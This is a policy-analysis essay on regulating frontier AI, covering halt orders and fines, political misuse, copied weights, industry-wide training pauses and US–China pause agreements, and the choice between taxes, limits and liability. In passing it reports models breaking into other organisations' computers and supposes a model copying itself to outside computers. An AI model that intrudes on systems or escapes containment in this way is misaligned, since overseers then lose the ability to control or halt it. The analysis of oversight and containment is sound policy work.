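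A year of fines at $20 million a day would total $7.3 billion, or 11% of that company's annual revenue. If the halted model brings in half of that revenue, the company would take in $89 million a day by defying the order and pay $20 million in fines. A company with $500 million of annual revenue, the smallest that the bill covers, takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the fine would be almost 15 times its daily revenue. A fixed daily fine therefore deters the richest developers least, and their models are the most likely to be dangerous.

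Competition gives a developer more reason to defy an order to stop. Based on figures in Gan's model of competing developers, gaining a month is worth about $27.5 billion to a developer that expects to be worth $1 trillion, while the fines for that month would be about $600 million.

Both bills also let the government go to court, and an executive who defies a judge can go to jail. The FRONTIER Act adds up to 10 years in prison for anyone who wilfully violates an emergency order. Chief executives can pass a fine on to shareholders, but not a prison sentence. In June, Anthropic took less than five hours to obey an order it thought mistaken. Open defiance by an established American company seems unlikely, and the fines matter most for slow or partial compliance. The AI Kill Switch Act addresses this by requiring officials to verify every shutdown.

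### Wrongful orders and compensation

Officials who act early will sometimes stop a model that was safe, so fast, broad orders on weak evidence make sense only for the largest dangers. An 18-day halt of a model that earns $50 million a day would cost $900 million in lost sales. If the feared catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the order is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of that catastrophe by at least 0.09 percentage points. If the feared incident would cost $1 billion, the FRONTIER Act's minimum for property damage, the order has to lower its chance by at least 90 percentage points.

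Lost sales are a rough measure of the loss to society. Customers can reduce that loss by switching to another model, and Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout June. But switching takes work. National Law Review advised companies to trace every internal tool that might call the banned models automatically and to check contracts and data rules before changing to a substitute. Organisations that used Mythos 5 to find security flaws in their own software also lost two weeks of that work, so the order may have left some systems less secure.

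Neither American bill provides compensation to developers or customers for a wrongful order. Compensation would make officials more careful and companies less afraid to report a fault that might lead to a shutdown. But it could also make officials too careful. A payment of $900 million would be 90 times the 2026 budget of the government's AI testing centre, and an agency that had to find the money itself would hardly ever issue an order.

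A reasonable compromise would be to pay compensation from general government funds, and only when a court or hearing finds that the order lacked adequate evidence. A developer whose model was dangerous would get nothing. Customers such as Legion have a stronger claim than developers, since they didn't create the danger and couldn't remove it. But there may be millions of them, and proving each one's loss could cost more than the loss.

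### Political misuse

A government that can close down one company's main product could use that power to punish the company. Before the June order, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The administration responded by telling federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and labelling the company a "supply chain risk", a label that Herrera and Nolan say no American business had received before. Sacks had publicly accused the company of using fear to shape regulation in its favour.

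Sacks denied that the export order had anything to do with the Pentagon dispute, and the facts fit more than one explanation. The warning came from one of Anthropic's own investors, and Axios reports that at least five other companies contacted officials. The administration lifted the order within three weeks, which would be odd if it had wanted to ruin the company. But the letter gave no reasons, so nobody outside the government could tell whether the order was a security measure or a reprisal.

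The FRONTIER Act would make abuse harder. The Secretary would have to send every order to Congress within three days and publish final orders, with redactions. No one in the executive branch, including the president, could lawfully restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except under this section of the Act. A developer could sue over any other attempt.

That clause has a gap because it depends on the reason officials give. Lutnick's letter cited the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, and a future Secretary could cite the same risk to use export law again. The Secretary must also consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but can overrule that official's advice, which would leave a great deal of discretion with one person.

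Informal pressure is harder still to regulate, because a company that gives way to a request never receives an order it could challenge in court. The government made its first demand in June by telephone, without an order. One person told Axios that companies would now avoid crossing the White House, and described the result as "a de-facto licensing regime". According to the lawyers on Mondaq, another developer announced on 26 June, the day of the first exemptions, that it was releasing its new models to a small group of partners first because the government had asked it to.

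### Copied weights

An order to stop serving a model works because the developer controls or rents the computers it runs on, but the order doesn't stop copies held by other people. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Anyone who has stolen the file can run it on their own chips even after the developer has switched off every server. If the developer published the weights, other people may hold thousands of copies.

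R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls can work only where there are physical chokepoints. An inspector can look for a machine by its serial number, but copies of a file are identical and can cross a border in minutes. Chips are a better chokepoint than files because a thief needs many chips to run a large model for many users, but far fewer are needed to run one copy for a single attack.

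Orders under the FRONTIER Act bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly helps to continue the forbidden activity, which could include a cloud company. They also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its answers, which stops a developer from renaming a halted model and releasing it again. But the Secretary has no practical way to enforce an order against a foreign laboratory that has already collected the answers it needs to train its own model. Fable 5 was public for four days before the June order, and switching it off could prevent further distillation but not undo any that had taken place.

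The AI Kill Switch Act requires a company to preserve the weights of a halted model so that investigators can find out what went wrong, but the preserved weights could be stolen. If the model has copied itself to outside computers, shutting down the original may remove the easiest way to study how the copies behave. The best protection against copies is security that is in place before the order. A Secretary who learns that the weights have already leaked would do better to warn likely targets and ask cloud companies to look for the model on their machines.

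## Pausing large training runs across the industry

A pause temporarily stops a whole class of training runs at every developer, unlike a halt order. In the earlier example of five developers, each would rather all five hazardous runs stopped than continued, but none gains by stopping alone.

A law that orders a pause has to settle which training runs it covers, how long it lasts, what work may continue, how officials check compliance and what ends the pause. These choices affect one another. For example, a pause meant to give safety researchers time must still let them work on models.

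### From an open letter to a bill

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on technological risks, published an open letter asking every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. The letter called for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. No industry-wide pause or government moratorium followed.

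The request returned in August 2026 in a different form. The AI Futures Project's *How to Pace the US Frontier* offers four ways to slow frontier development. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* describes what officials would have to observe to enforce each one.

| Proposal | Example | What officials would have to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause on improving frontier models | All computing power serves customers | That no chips train or improve a model |
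| Minimum shares of computing power | 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research | How developers classify their computing |
| Delay before researchers may use new models to build the next ones | Nine months | Which model the researchers use |
| Ceiling on risk | 1% existential risk per company per month | The risk itself, as outside assessors judge it |

In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slower gains in capability could allow an extra year or two for alignment, interpretability and testing. He asked for outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. The 2023 letter had asked for a pause of a set number of months. A risk ceiling fits the reason for slowing down better than a date does, but a date is easier to apply because officials cannot yet measure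 existential risk.

Senator Bernie Sanders went further by proposing an outright ban on superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to seek one. He announced his bill on 3 September, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

### Which runs the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act covers

The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI. Sanders introduced it in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September, and Representative Greg Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House the next day, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the pause's threshold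 every year.

On the chip from the earlier levy example, a training run of 10^25 operations takes about 6.9 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million, which many companies could afford. By June 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the computing power used to train well-known models, had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 operations.

| Model | Released | Estimated training operations | Above 10^25? |
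|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 2024 | 4 × 10^25 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | 2024 | 3 × 10^24 | No |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | Yes |

The estimates for Llama and DeepSeek are easy to check, because training takes roughly six operations per weight for every token. Llama has 405 billion weights and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Compute thresholds tend to miss capable models that take less compute to train, such as DeepSeek-V3, which outperforms the original GPT-4 on most tests but falls below the threshold because it uses only 37 billion of its weights on each token.

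The permanent ban depends on a definition rather than a numerical threshold, and the sponsors changed that definition during September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, at first covered any system that matched or exceeded human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. Existing models arguably meet that test. The sponsors' later statement, in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires a system to exceed human performance across most domains or be capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. The narrower wording matters because the pause would be temporary, while a model that counted as superintelligence could never be sold.

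### What stops, what continues and what ends the pause

During the pause, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune covered systems, or deploy any they had not yet released. They could keep serving models that customers already use. "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT," Casar said in Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

The rule against modifying models could hinder safety work. If researchers found a new jailbreak, the developer could not retrain its model to resist it. It could add a separate filter, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June, if the filter model was small enough to fall below the threshold. Much alignment research also consists of training a model in several ways and comparing the results. Researchers could still test existing models, study their inner workings and experiment on smaller ones, but they could not try a new training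 method on the models that worry them most. Congress could let officials approve fine-tuning for safety, but developers would then have a reason to describe capability work as safety work.

The pause has no end date and lasts until the new department is fully staffed and has written its safety rules. The FRONTIER Act gives an official in an existing department 180 days to write the main rules. A new cabinet department would also need money from Congress and a Senate-confirmed secretary, so the pause seems likely to last more than a year.

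Tying the end of the pause to staffing also gives the president great power over its length. The president could prolong it by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by appointing officials who write weak rules within weeks. A better condition would set a latest end date and include something independent experts can check, such as whether developers can contain their models during training.

After the pause, a company would need a federal charter to build advanced AI and approval before releasing each model. It would have to give regulators full access to its systems, staff and facilities. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the department could order a dangerous system off the internet or have it disabled.

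People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. Others could face a 10-year ban from the industry. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution. Dissolution threatens the richest developers far more than a daily fine does, but officials might hesitate to seek such a severe penalty for a single unauthorised fine-tuning job.

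Both bills are still in committee and will lapse when the new Congress meets in January. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor, wants the pause to top the Democratic agenda on the first day. But a simple majority in each chamber cannot override a veto. President Trump told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

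### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped on their own

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily stopped some work in 2026 after their models broke into other organisations' computers. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. Reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August while it strengthened its controls. Anthropic reported on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

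OpenAI's 11-day pause in September was wider and covered training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The company said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Neither company needed anyone else's agreement to restart.

OpenAI had already stopped some of its training when Sanders's office said, in a statement MeriTalk quotes, that no AI company had taken "meaningful steps" to honour earlier promises to pause, so the claim was too strong. But OpenAI paused to repair its own systems, and competitors could keep working. It released Astra six days after restarting its largest run. The pauses do show that a developer can stop major training within days and resume it later, which weakens the objection that a legal pause would be technically unworkable.

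### The case for a binding pause, and the case against

Supporters' best argument is that a developer that wants to slow down can't do so safely while its rivals continue. Hours after Sanders and Casar presented the bill, the heads of two leading AI companies told the UN Security Council that they were willing to slow down and urged governments to agree on global rules. A binding pause would let them do so without falling behind. Some of their own staff want one. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, calls an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026).

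Supporters can add that a pause would only delay progress by some months or years if the danger turns out to be small, whereas people may permanently lose control of AI if the danger is real and nobody pauses.

Opponents reply that a pause would do certain harm to prevent a speculative catastrophe. People with diseases that better AI might help to cure would have to wait longer. Companies have offered models of GPT-4's size to the public since 2023 without a catastrophe, yet the bill would stop anyone from training a new one for a period that nobody can predict. Opponents also argue that American developers would stop while Chinese developers continued, and that development could advance suddenly when the pause ended.

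### Computing power keeps growing

A leap after a pause is possible because chip factories and data center builders keep working while training stops. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year. If developers keep adding computing power at that rate during a pause of *t* months, they end it with 5^(*t*/12) times as much as they had at the start.

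| Length of pause | Computing power at the end, if it grows fivefold a year | If it grows fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.5 times | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 2.2 times | 2 times |
| 12 months | 5 times | 4 times |
| 24 months | 25 times | 16 times |

If the largest run before a six-month pause used 10^27 operations, the first run afterwards could use 2.2 × 10^27, about what it would have used without the pause. Developers would skip the models in between, and testers would lose the chance to learn from them. Better methods would make the jump larger. If researchers halve the operations needed for a given ability every year, and can continue this work on small models during the pause, the first run afterwards would be equivalent to one using about 3.2 times as many operations as the last run before it.

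*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* shows how much of a delay this wipes out. Its scenario is the same 18-month takeoff as in Gan's other models, with computing power growing fourfold a year, which doubles the speed of research. If a developer pauses for a year at the start and then returns to full speed, the time *t* at which it finishes satisfies

2^(*t*/12) = 2^(18/12) + 2^(12/12) − 1 = 3.83

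so *t* is 23.2 months. The year's pause delays the end of the takeoff by only about five months.

A developer that catches up quickly after a pause spends fewer months at each dangerous level, so catching up is not necessarily more dangerous. In the risk model, a year's pause at the start would lower the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, even if safety research achieved nothing. A pause beginning after month 12.8 would raise it, because the developer would be waiting with a more dangerous AI system in use. But these results assume that advancing twice as fast doubles the monthly risk of advancing. If haste makes people careless, the risk could more than double, and catching up could make even an early pause harmful.

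One remedy is to slow the supply of chips and data centers. In March, Sanders proposed a bill, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (U.S. Senate, 2026), that would stop construction until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI's dangers. Local voters are also slowing construction. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, cites a count of about 33 restrictive measures that passed in the November elections, mostly because of electricity bills and noise. A moratorium would not affect chips in existing data centers, however, and it would restrict hospitals' computing as well as frontier training.

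A law could instead limit how fast developers restart. If a developer has four times the computing power after a one-year pause, it can follow its original schedule, one year late, by giving capability research 12.5% of its chips instead of 50%. If computing power grows fivefold a year, the equivalent limit after a six-month pause is about 22%. Every later model is then delayed by the full length of the pause, and the developer can use the spare chips to serve customers or do safety research.

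### What safety researchers could do with the time

A delay is most useful if researchers learn how to make the next models safer. In Gan's scenario, a month of safety research using its usual 5% share of computing power reduces all later hazard by 8.3%. These reductions compound, and the total depends on who gets the chips no longer used for capability research.

| Use of computing power during a 12-month pause | Speed of safety learning | Later hazard removed |
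|---|---|---|
| Everything goes to customers | Half the usual speed | 40% |
| Safety research keeps its 5% | Usual speed | 64% |
| Capability research's 50% moves to safety | 2.16 times the usual speed | 89% |

In the last case, safety research gets 11 times as much computing power but progresses only about twice as fast, because extra chips bring diminishing returns and some learning doesn't require chips. A pause of this type at the start of the takeoff lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%, if the developer then follows its original schedule a year late. If a similar pause starts six weeks later and ends with a return to full research effort, the chance is 20%. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would probably achieve less with the same chips, since it would stop researchers from fine-tuning the largest models.

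These figures cannot prove that a pause works, because Gan's value for the productivity of safety research is based on the assumption that a pause works. The model is more useful for comparing pause designs. Across ten sets of assumptions about safety research, moving chips from capability research to safety research for a year lowered the chance of catastrophe by 21 to 68 percentage points. The effect of a risk ceiling ranged from a 74-point decrease to a 24-point increase, because a ceiling slows development mainly at the end, when the models in use are most dangerous.

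The timing of a pause matters for the same reason. With safety research at its usual share, a month's delay stops being worthwhile 15.9 months into the 18-month takeoff. It is usually best to pause early, unless early research soon goes out of date. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the takeoff, and half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies by then, the best time to begin the pause is about nine months in.

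The model also shows why a pause can't guarantee both a fixed length and a fixed level of safety. In the scenario, safety knowledge must reduce the final AI model's danger by a factor of 57 to meet a ceiling of about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. That takes 17.2 months even with every chip devoted to safety work. The leading country can tolerate a year's delay on top of the 18-month takeoff, so 30 months are available.

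If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, 30 months are too few under any policy, and officials would have to let development continue above the ceiling or give up the lead. At 69%, one workable policy stays under the ceiling and keeps the lead, but customers get no service until the takeoff ends at month 30. Over five years, they lose 13% of the value they would have received. If Gan's assumption is right, the policy of this type with the smallest loss needs only 7.5 months of pure safety research, and customers lose 4.1%. Nobody has measured the true productivity, so lawmakers who set an end date for a pause risk ending it before development is safe, while those who require proof of safety can't know when the pause will end.

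### Finding a hidden training run

A large training run is hard to hide because it needs thousands of chips working together and the electricity to run them. The table assumes the same chip as before, which draws 1.4 kilowatts including cooling.

| Chips | Time to reach 10^25 operations | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 289 days | 1.4 megawatts |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 14 megawatts |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 140 megawatts |

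A short pause is easier to police than a long one. A thousand chips could sit unnoticed in an ordinary commercial building. They could not finish a covered run within six months, but they could complete two over two years.

Officials could begin with chip makers' sales records and count the chips in each declared data centre. Cloud companies already meter each customer's use for billing. They do not routinely record whether a job is training or inference, but *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* cites research on telling the two apart. During a pause, cloud companies could refuse any job that links thousands of chips for weeks. Where a developer owns its data centre, inspectors would have to do this work instead, and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act gives regulators the access they would need.

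During a pause, inspectors would find it hard to tell permitted work from forbidden work. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time producing answers, so from outside the training looks like serving customers. A pause that allows safety research is even harder to check, because inspectors have to know what the researchers are trying to learn as well as whether the chips are training a model.

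The ban on fine-tuning would be the hardest part to enforce. Fine-tuning that uses a thousandth of the operations in a 10^25-operation training run takes about 6,900 chip-hours, or about three days on 100 chips. Llama 3.1 405B is above the threshold, and anyone who has already downloaded it can modify it on rented machines. Officials could watch the largest developers closely but would have little chance of catching everyone else.

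### If the rival is in another country

American officials can inspect data centres in Texas but not in China. How long the United States could pause alone depends on how Chinese developers make progress. If they mostly copy American work, they would slow down as they ran out of things to copy.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts this into a formula. If *u* is the follower's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research, the time it needs to catch a leader that stops is

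its lag behind the leader × (1 + *u*) · ln(1 + *u*) / *u*

If four-fifths of the follower's progress comes from copying, *u* is 4 and the multiplier is about 2. A follower six months behind then needs a year to catch up, compared with six months if it copies nothing.

Under these assumptions, if the leader alone pauses for a year while safety research continues, the chance of a catastrophe caused by either country falls from 80% to 29%. If both pause for a year, it falls to 27%. The advantage of an agreement is that it can last longer. A two-year joint pause lowers the chance to 7% if the danger ends everywhere once one country completes the takeoff safely. If the other country's AI remains dangerous until that country also finishes, the chance is 79%, so nearly all the benefit depends on the danger ending with the first safe takeoff.

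The model also supports part of the opponents' case. If the follower keeps racing, a risk ceiling on the leader lowers the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65% but raises the combined chance from 80% to 97%. The ceiling slows the leader late, when both countries have dangerous systems. One-sided restraint can therefore raise the combined risk, although an early pause of up to a year does not in this model.

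Two countries that agree to pause still have a reason to cheat. In Gan's example, each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances and succeeds gets 3.2, leaving the other with 0.6. If inspectors catch the cheating in time, the other country restarts and both get 1.0. Pausing honestly is the better choice if the chance of getting caught is at least 32%, because the expected payoff from cheating at that point is 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5. Inspection therefore doesn't have to be near-perfect to deter cheating, but at 32% a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

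Inspectors have to detect a secret training programme before it catches up, which gets harder every month of a pause because chips accumulate and a programme that starts later moves faster. Faster detection costs more, and each country will pay for it only while the agreement leaves that country better off than racing would.

| Months into the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Each country's payoff from the agreement, after inspection costs | Better than racing (1.0)? |
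|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 | No |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of inspection extends this limit to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost prevents the agreement from ever starting. If the leading country needs two months to restart after discovering cheating, the limit falls to 10.9 months. If both countries commit to doing the same amount of safety research and inspectors check that they do, cooperation becomes safer and the limit rises to 25.5 months.

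Agreement is hardest between closely matched rivals. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, which is too fast for any agreement at the example's inspection cost. Growth in computing power shortens the warning time, so the equations imply that an agreement to stop adding chips would keep it at 12 months. This is a stronger argument for limiting data centres than any benefit from a moratorium in one country.

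Gan chose the payoffs and inspection costs for illustration, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. The example assumes that even briefly overtaking a rival is valuable, even though the original leader would still finish the takeoff first after restarting. It also counts only the money spent on inspection. Governments may care more about secrecy, because an inspector who can tell what a data centre is training may also learn about military work.

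Greater danger does not always make an agreement easier. If racing carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, a country that catches its rival cheating may prefer to keep waiting rather than join a race that would probably kill its own people. The rival can foresee this, so the threat to restart doesn't deter it from cheating. In the model, the threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made racing less dangerous.

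The AI Futures Project's Plan A is the most detailed proposal for such an agreement. The United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each country would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and training could take place only in audited clusters. The five-year pause is more than three times as long as Gan's example can support, so the plan would need much cheaper inspection, a limit on chips or some other way to preserve warning time.

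The United States and China are far from agreeing to pause large training runs. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. The channel could carry a warning about an escaped model, but the announcement set no limits on training and gave neither country a right to inspect the other. Earlier the same week, Trump told the UN General Assembly that he wanted no part of international AI regulation.

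## Which instrument fits which problem

A government can narrow the choice among public funding, a levy, mandatory testing, a halt order and a pause by asking six questions about the problem.

| Question | What the answer favours |
|---|---|
| How much time is there? | Hours or days: a halt order. Months or years: go on to the next question. |
| How large is the harm, and can anyone undo it? | Catastrophic or irreversible: tests, approval or a limit before the harm occurs. Small and repairable: a tax or liability. |
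| Who knows how to avoid the harm, and at what cost? | Nobody: publicly funded research. Developers: a tax or liability, which leaves the method to them. Officials: a required standard. |
| How well can officials measure the danger? | On a continuous scale: a tax. Only as a pass or a fail: a standard. Not at all: publicly funded measurement. |
| How far do developers and officials disagree about the risk? | Slightly: a tax or liability. Widely: a limited trial, then approval. |
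| Could developers pay for the damage, and would victims sue them? | Yes: liability. No: rules in advance, or compulsory insurance. |

The answers will often conflict. If developers know best how to prevent a catastrophe, their knowledge is a reason for a tax, but the size of the harm is a reason for a limit. A sensible rule is to give priority to the question nearer the top of the table, because mistakes there are harder to repair. A government that imposes a limit where a tax would do wastes some money, but one that relies on lawsuits to deter an irreversible catastrophe can't correct its mistake after the catastrophe happens.

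The Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy*, a guide for legislators, also treats speed and irreversibility as reasons to act before harm occurs. But officials who act early have to predict the harm, and they may restrict harmless uses of a general-purpose technology. Acting afterwards lets lawmakers learn from what went wrong, but victims then have to seek compensation for harm they have already suffered, and those who cannot afford lawyers may never get it.

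### A tax or a limit

If officials knew exactly what every precaution cost and achieved, a tax and a limit would work equally well. They could tax developers for skipping safety work, at a rate that led them to do the right amount, or order that amount directly. Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), asks which is better when officials are unsure of the costs. A tax sets the rate but leaves developers to decide how much safety work to do. If officials instead limit danger, they are in effect requiring a level of safety without knowing what it will cost to meet.

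His answer is a formula:

advantage of a tax = *s*²(*B''* + *C''*) / (2*C''*²)

Here *s*² is the variance of officials' error in estimating the marginal cost, which is the cost of one more unit of safety. *C''* measures how steeply that cost rises as developers do more. *B''* measures how the benefit of one more unit changes, and it is negative because each extra unit helps less than the one before. The result favours a tax if it is positive and a limit if it is negative.

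Suppose officials expect 10 units of safety work to be best, but the marginal cost is equally likely to be 2 higher or 2 lower than they think, so *s*² is 4. If *C''* is 1, a tax leads developers to do 8 units when costs are high and 12 when costs are low, while a limit gives 10 units either way. The table shows what happens when costs are high, and the losses are the same when costs are low.

| | Benefits fall steeply (*B''* = −3) | Benefits fall gently (*B''* = −0.5) |
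|---|---|---|
| Best amount of safety work | 9.5 units | 8.7 units |
| Amount under a tax | 8 units | 8 units |
| Loss from having the wrong amount under a tax | 4.5 | 0.33 |
| Amount under a limit | 10 units | 10 units |
| Loss from having the wrong amount under a limit | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| Advantage of a tax | −4 | +1 |

Officials should therefore set a limit when *B''* is −3 and a tax when it is −0.5. Benefits fall steeply near a critical point, such as the level of defence that just stops an attack. Isolating a dangerous model during testing probably has such a point, because slightly too little isolation may be as bad as none. Errors in a customer-service chatbot are different, because each one avoided is worth about as much as the last.

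Weitzman thinks emergencies favour direct orders. If a rescue needs a certain number of flights, offering airlines a price might bring too few planes, and that would be a disaster.

The formula applies to AI only if officials can measure the safety they are pricing. Weitzman gives the example of an open-pit mine, where nobody can record how much pollution seeps into the ground but an inspector can easily check what equipment the mine uses. Similarly, an official can't measure how much danger a model poses but can check whether its developer has cut a test site off from the internet. That favours a standard even where the formula favours a tax. The formula also applies only if officials can't correct their choice quickly, since a tax they could adjust every day would work as well as a limit.

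The formula assumes that officials make only small errors about cost, but they could misjudge the cost of controlling an advanced model by a factor of ten, so the sign of the result is more useful than its size. The formula also leaves out races, in which developers respond to one another as well as to the tax.

Another assumption is that surprises about costs are unrelated to surprises about benefits. That seems doubtful for AI, because a model that is unusually hard to control may be both more expensive to make safe and more dangerous if left unsafe. A tax would then let developers do less when safety mattered most. The correction is the covariance of the two surprises divided by *C''*, which is subtracted from the tax's advantage. If the covariance is 2, the advantage of +1 in the table becomes −1, and officials should set a limit instead.

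Having several developers strengthens the case for a tax, because a single tax rate leads those with low costs to do more of the work, which a uniform limit cannot do. With five developers whose costs vary independently, Weitzman's extended formula changes the −4 in the table to +0.8, which favours a tax. If the correlation between their costs is 0.5, the result is −1.6, which favours a limit. Frontier developers use similar chips and methods, so their costs probably vary together, and having several of them is only a weak argument for a tax.

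The formula also gives a reason to expect countries to disagree. Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, finds that each jurisdiction does best for itself by applying the original rule to its own costs and benefits, if uncertainties are independent across jurisdictions. A country that gets only a fifth of the benefit of its own precautions would see a slope of −0.6 instead of −3, so it would choose a tax even though a limit would be better for all countries together.

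Faivre and Cen think violations of rights, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, may be poorly suited to taxation. A tax on discrimination would let a company pay to keep discriminating.

### Where tradable permits fit

Under tradable permits, officials fix a total and companies buy and sell shares of it. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes such permits for AI computation to reward efficiency, reduce emissions and let universities and small companies earn money by using less computing power.

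Leading carbon markets give away many of their permits, and Bornstein and Bedi describe two ways to do this. Grandfathering gives each company permits for a fraction of its past use, so at a fraction of 0.9, a developer that used 100 units gets permits for 90. Benchmarking bases the allowance on a company's current output and how much an efficient company would use to produce it. This rewards efficiency but suits safety badly, because a developer that doubles its output gets twice the allowance.

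Even a fixed limit on total computing power does not limit the most dangerous training run. Suppose officials allow 10^27 operations a year and give each of five developers tradable permits for 2 × 10^26. If one developer buys all the permits, it can train a single model with five times as much computing power as its own permits allowed, and that model may be far more dangerous.

*Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* finds that fixed limits can work better than tradable ones when the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes. Security at one company does not make up for a lack of it at another, so tradable permits for weak security would be a mistake. Permits make more sense for slowing the growth of total AI computing, with a separate ceiling on each training run. These permits should expire, or a developer could save several years' worth for one enormous run. With only a few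 buyers, the richest could hoard permits to keep rivals out.

### Liability or rules in advance

Taxes and limits apply before anyone is hurt, whereas liability makes the developer pay afterwards. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) compares liability with safety rules on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run. He concludes that liability suits ordinary accidents, while major hazards to health and the environment need direct rules.

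His companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), puts part of this into an equation. Society wants each company to choose the spending on care, *x*, that minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) · *h*

where *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident and *h* the harm it would do. Under liability, the company instead minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) · *q* · min(*h*, *y*)

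where *q* is the chance that victims sue successfully, *y* is what the company owns, and min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of the harm and the company's assets. If *q* is below 1 or *y* is below *h*, the company spends too little. Rules avoid that problem but create another. The regulator doesn't know how much harm each company could do, so it has to set one standard for all of them.

For example, suppose one developer could cause $4 million of harm and another $196 million, and a developer that spends $*x* million on care has a 1/(1 + *x*) chance of an accident. Both could pay for the harm in full, but victims sue successfully only a quarter of the time. The table shows each developer's spending on care, then the sum of that spending and the expected harm, in millions of dollars.

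| | Low-risk developer | High-risk developer | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Spends 1, costs 3 | Spends 13, costs 27 | 30 |
| Liability alone | Spends 0, costs 4 | Spends 6, costs 34 | 38 |
| One standard for both, set at 9 | Spends 9, costs 9.4 | Spends 9, costs 28.6 | 38 |
| Liability and a standard of 1 | Spends 1, costs 3 | Spends 6, costs 34 | 37 |

Using both a safety standard and liability is best here. The standard can be much lower than it would be without liability, because the threat of lawsuits makes the high-risk developer do more than the minimum. But if that developer owned only $16 million, it would expect to pay at most $4 million after an accident and would spend just $1 million on care. The total cost of its care and expected harm would rise to $99 million. Officials should then return to the standard of $9 million, and liability would add nothing.

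Whether an AI developer can pay for the harm it causes depends mostly on the size of the harm. A developer worth $100 billion can pay for a $1 billion accident, but it could pay for at most 1% of the damage from a $10 trillion catastrophe.

### When developers and officials disagree about the danger

Liability also fails when a developer, even a very rich one, is convinced that its model is safe. Suppose a model earns $10 per user, and officials expect it to do $15 of harm per user to other people, but the developer expects $5. Even if the law makes the developer pay for all the harm, it expects to keep $5 per user and releases the model.

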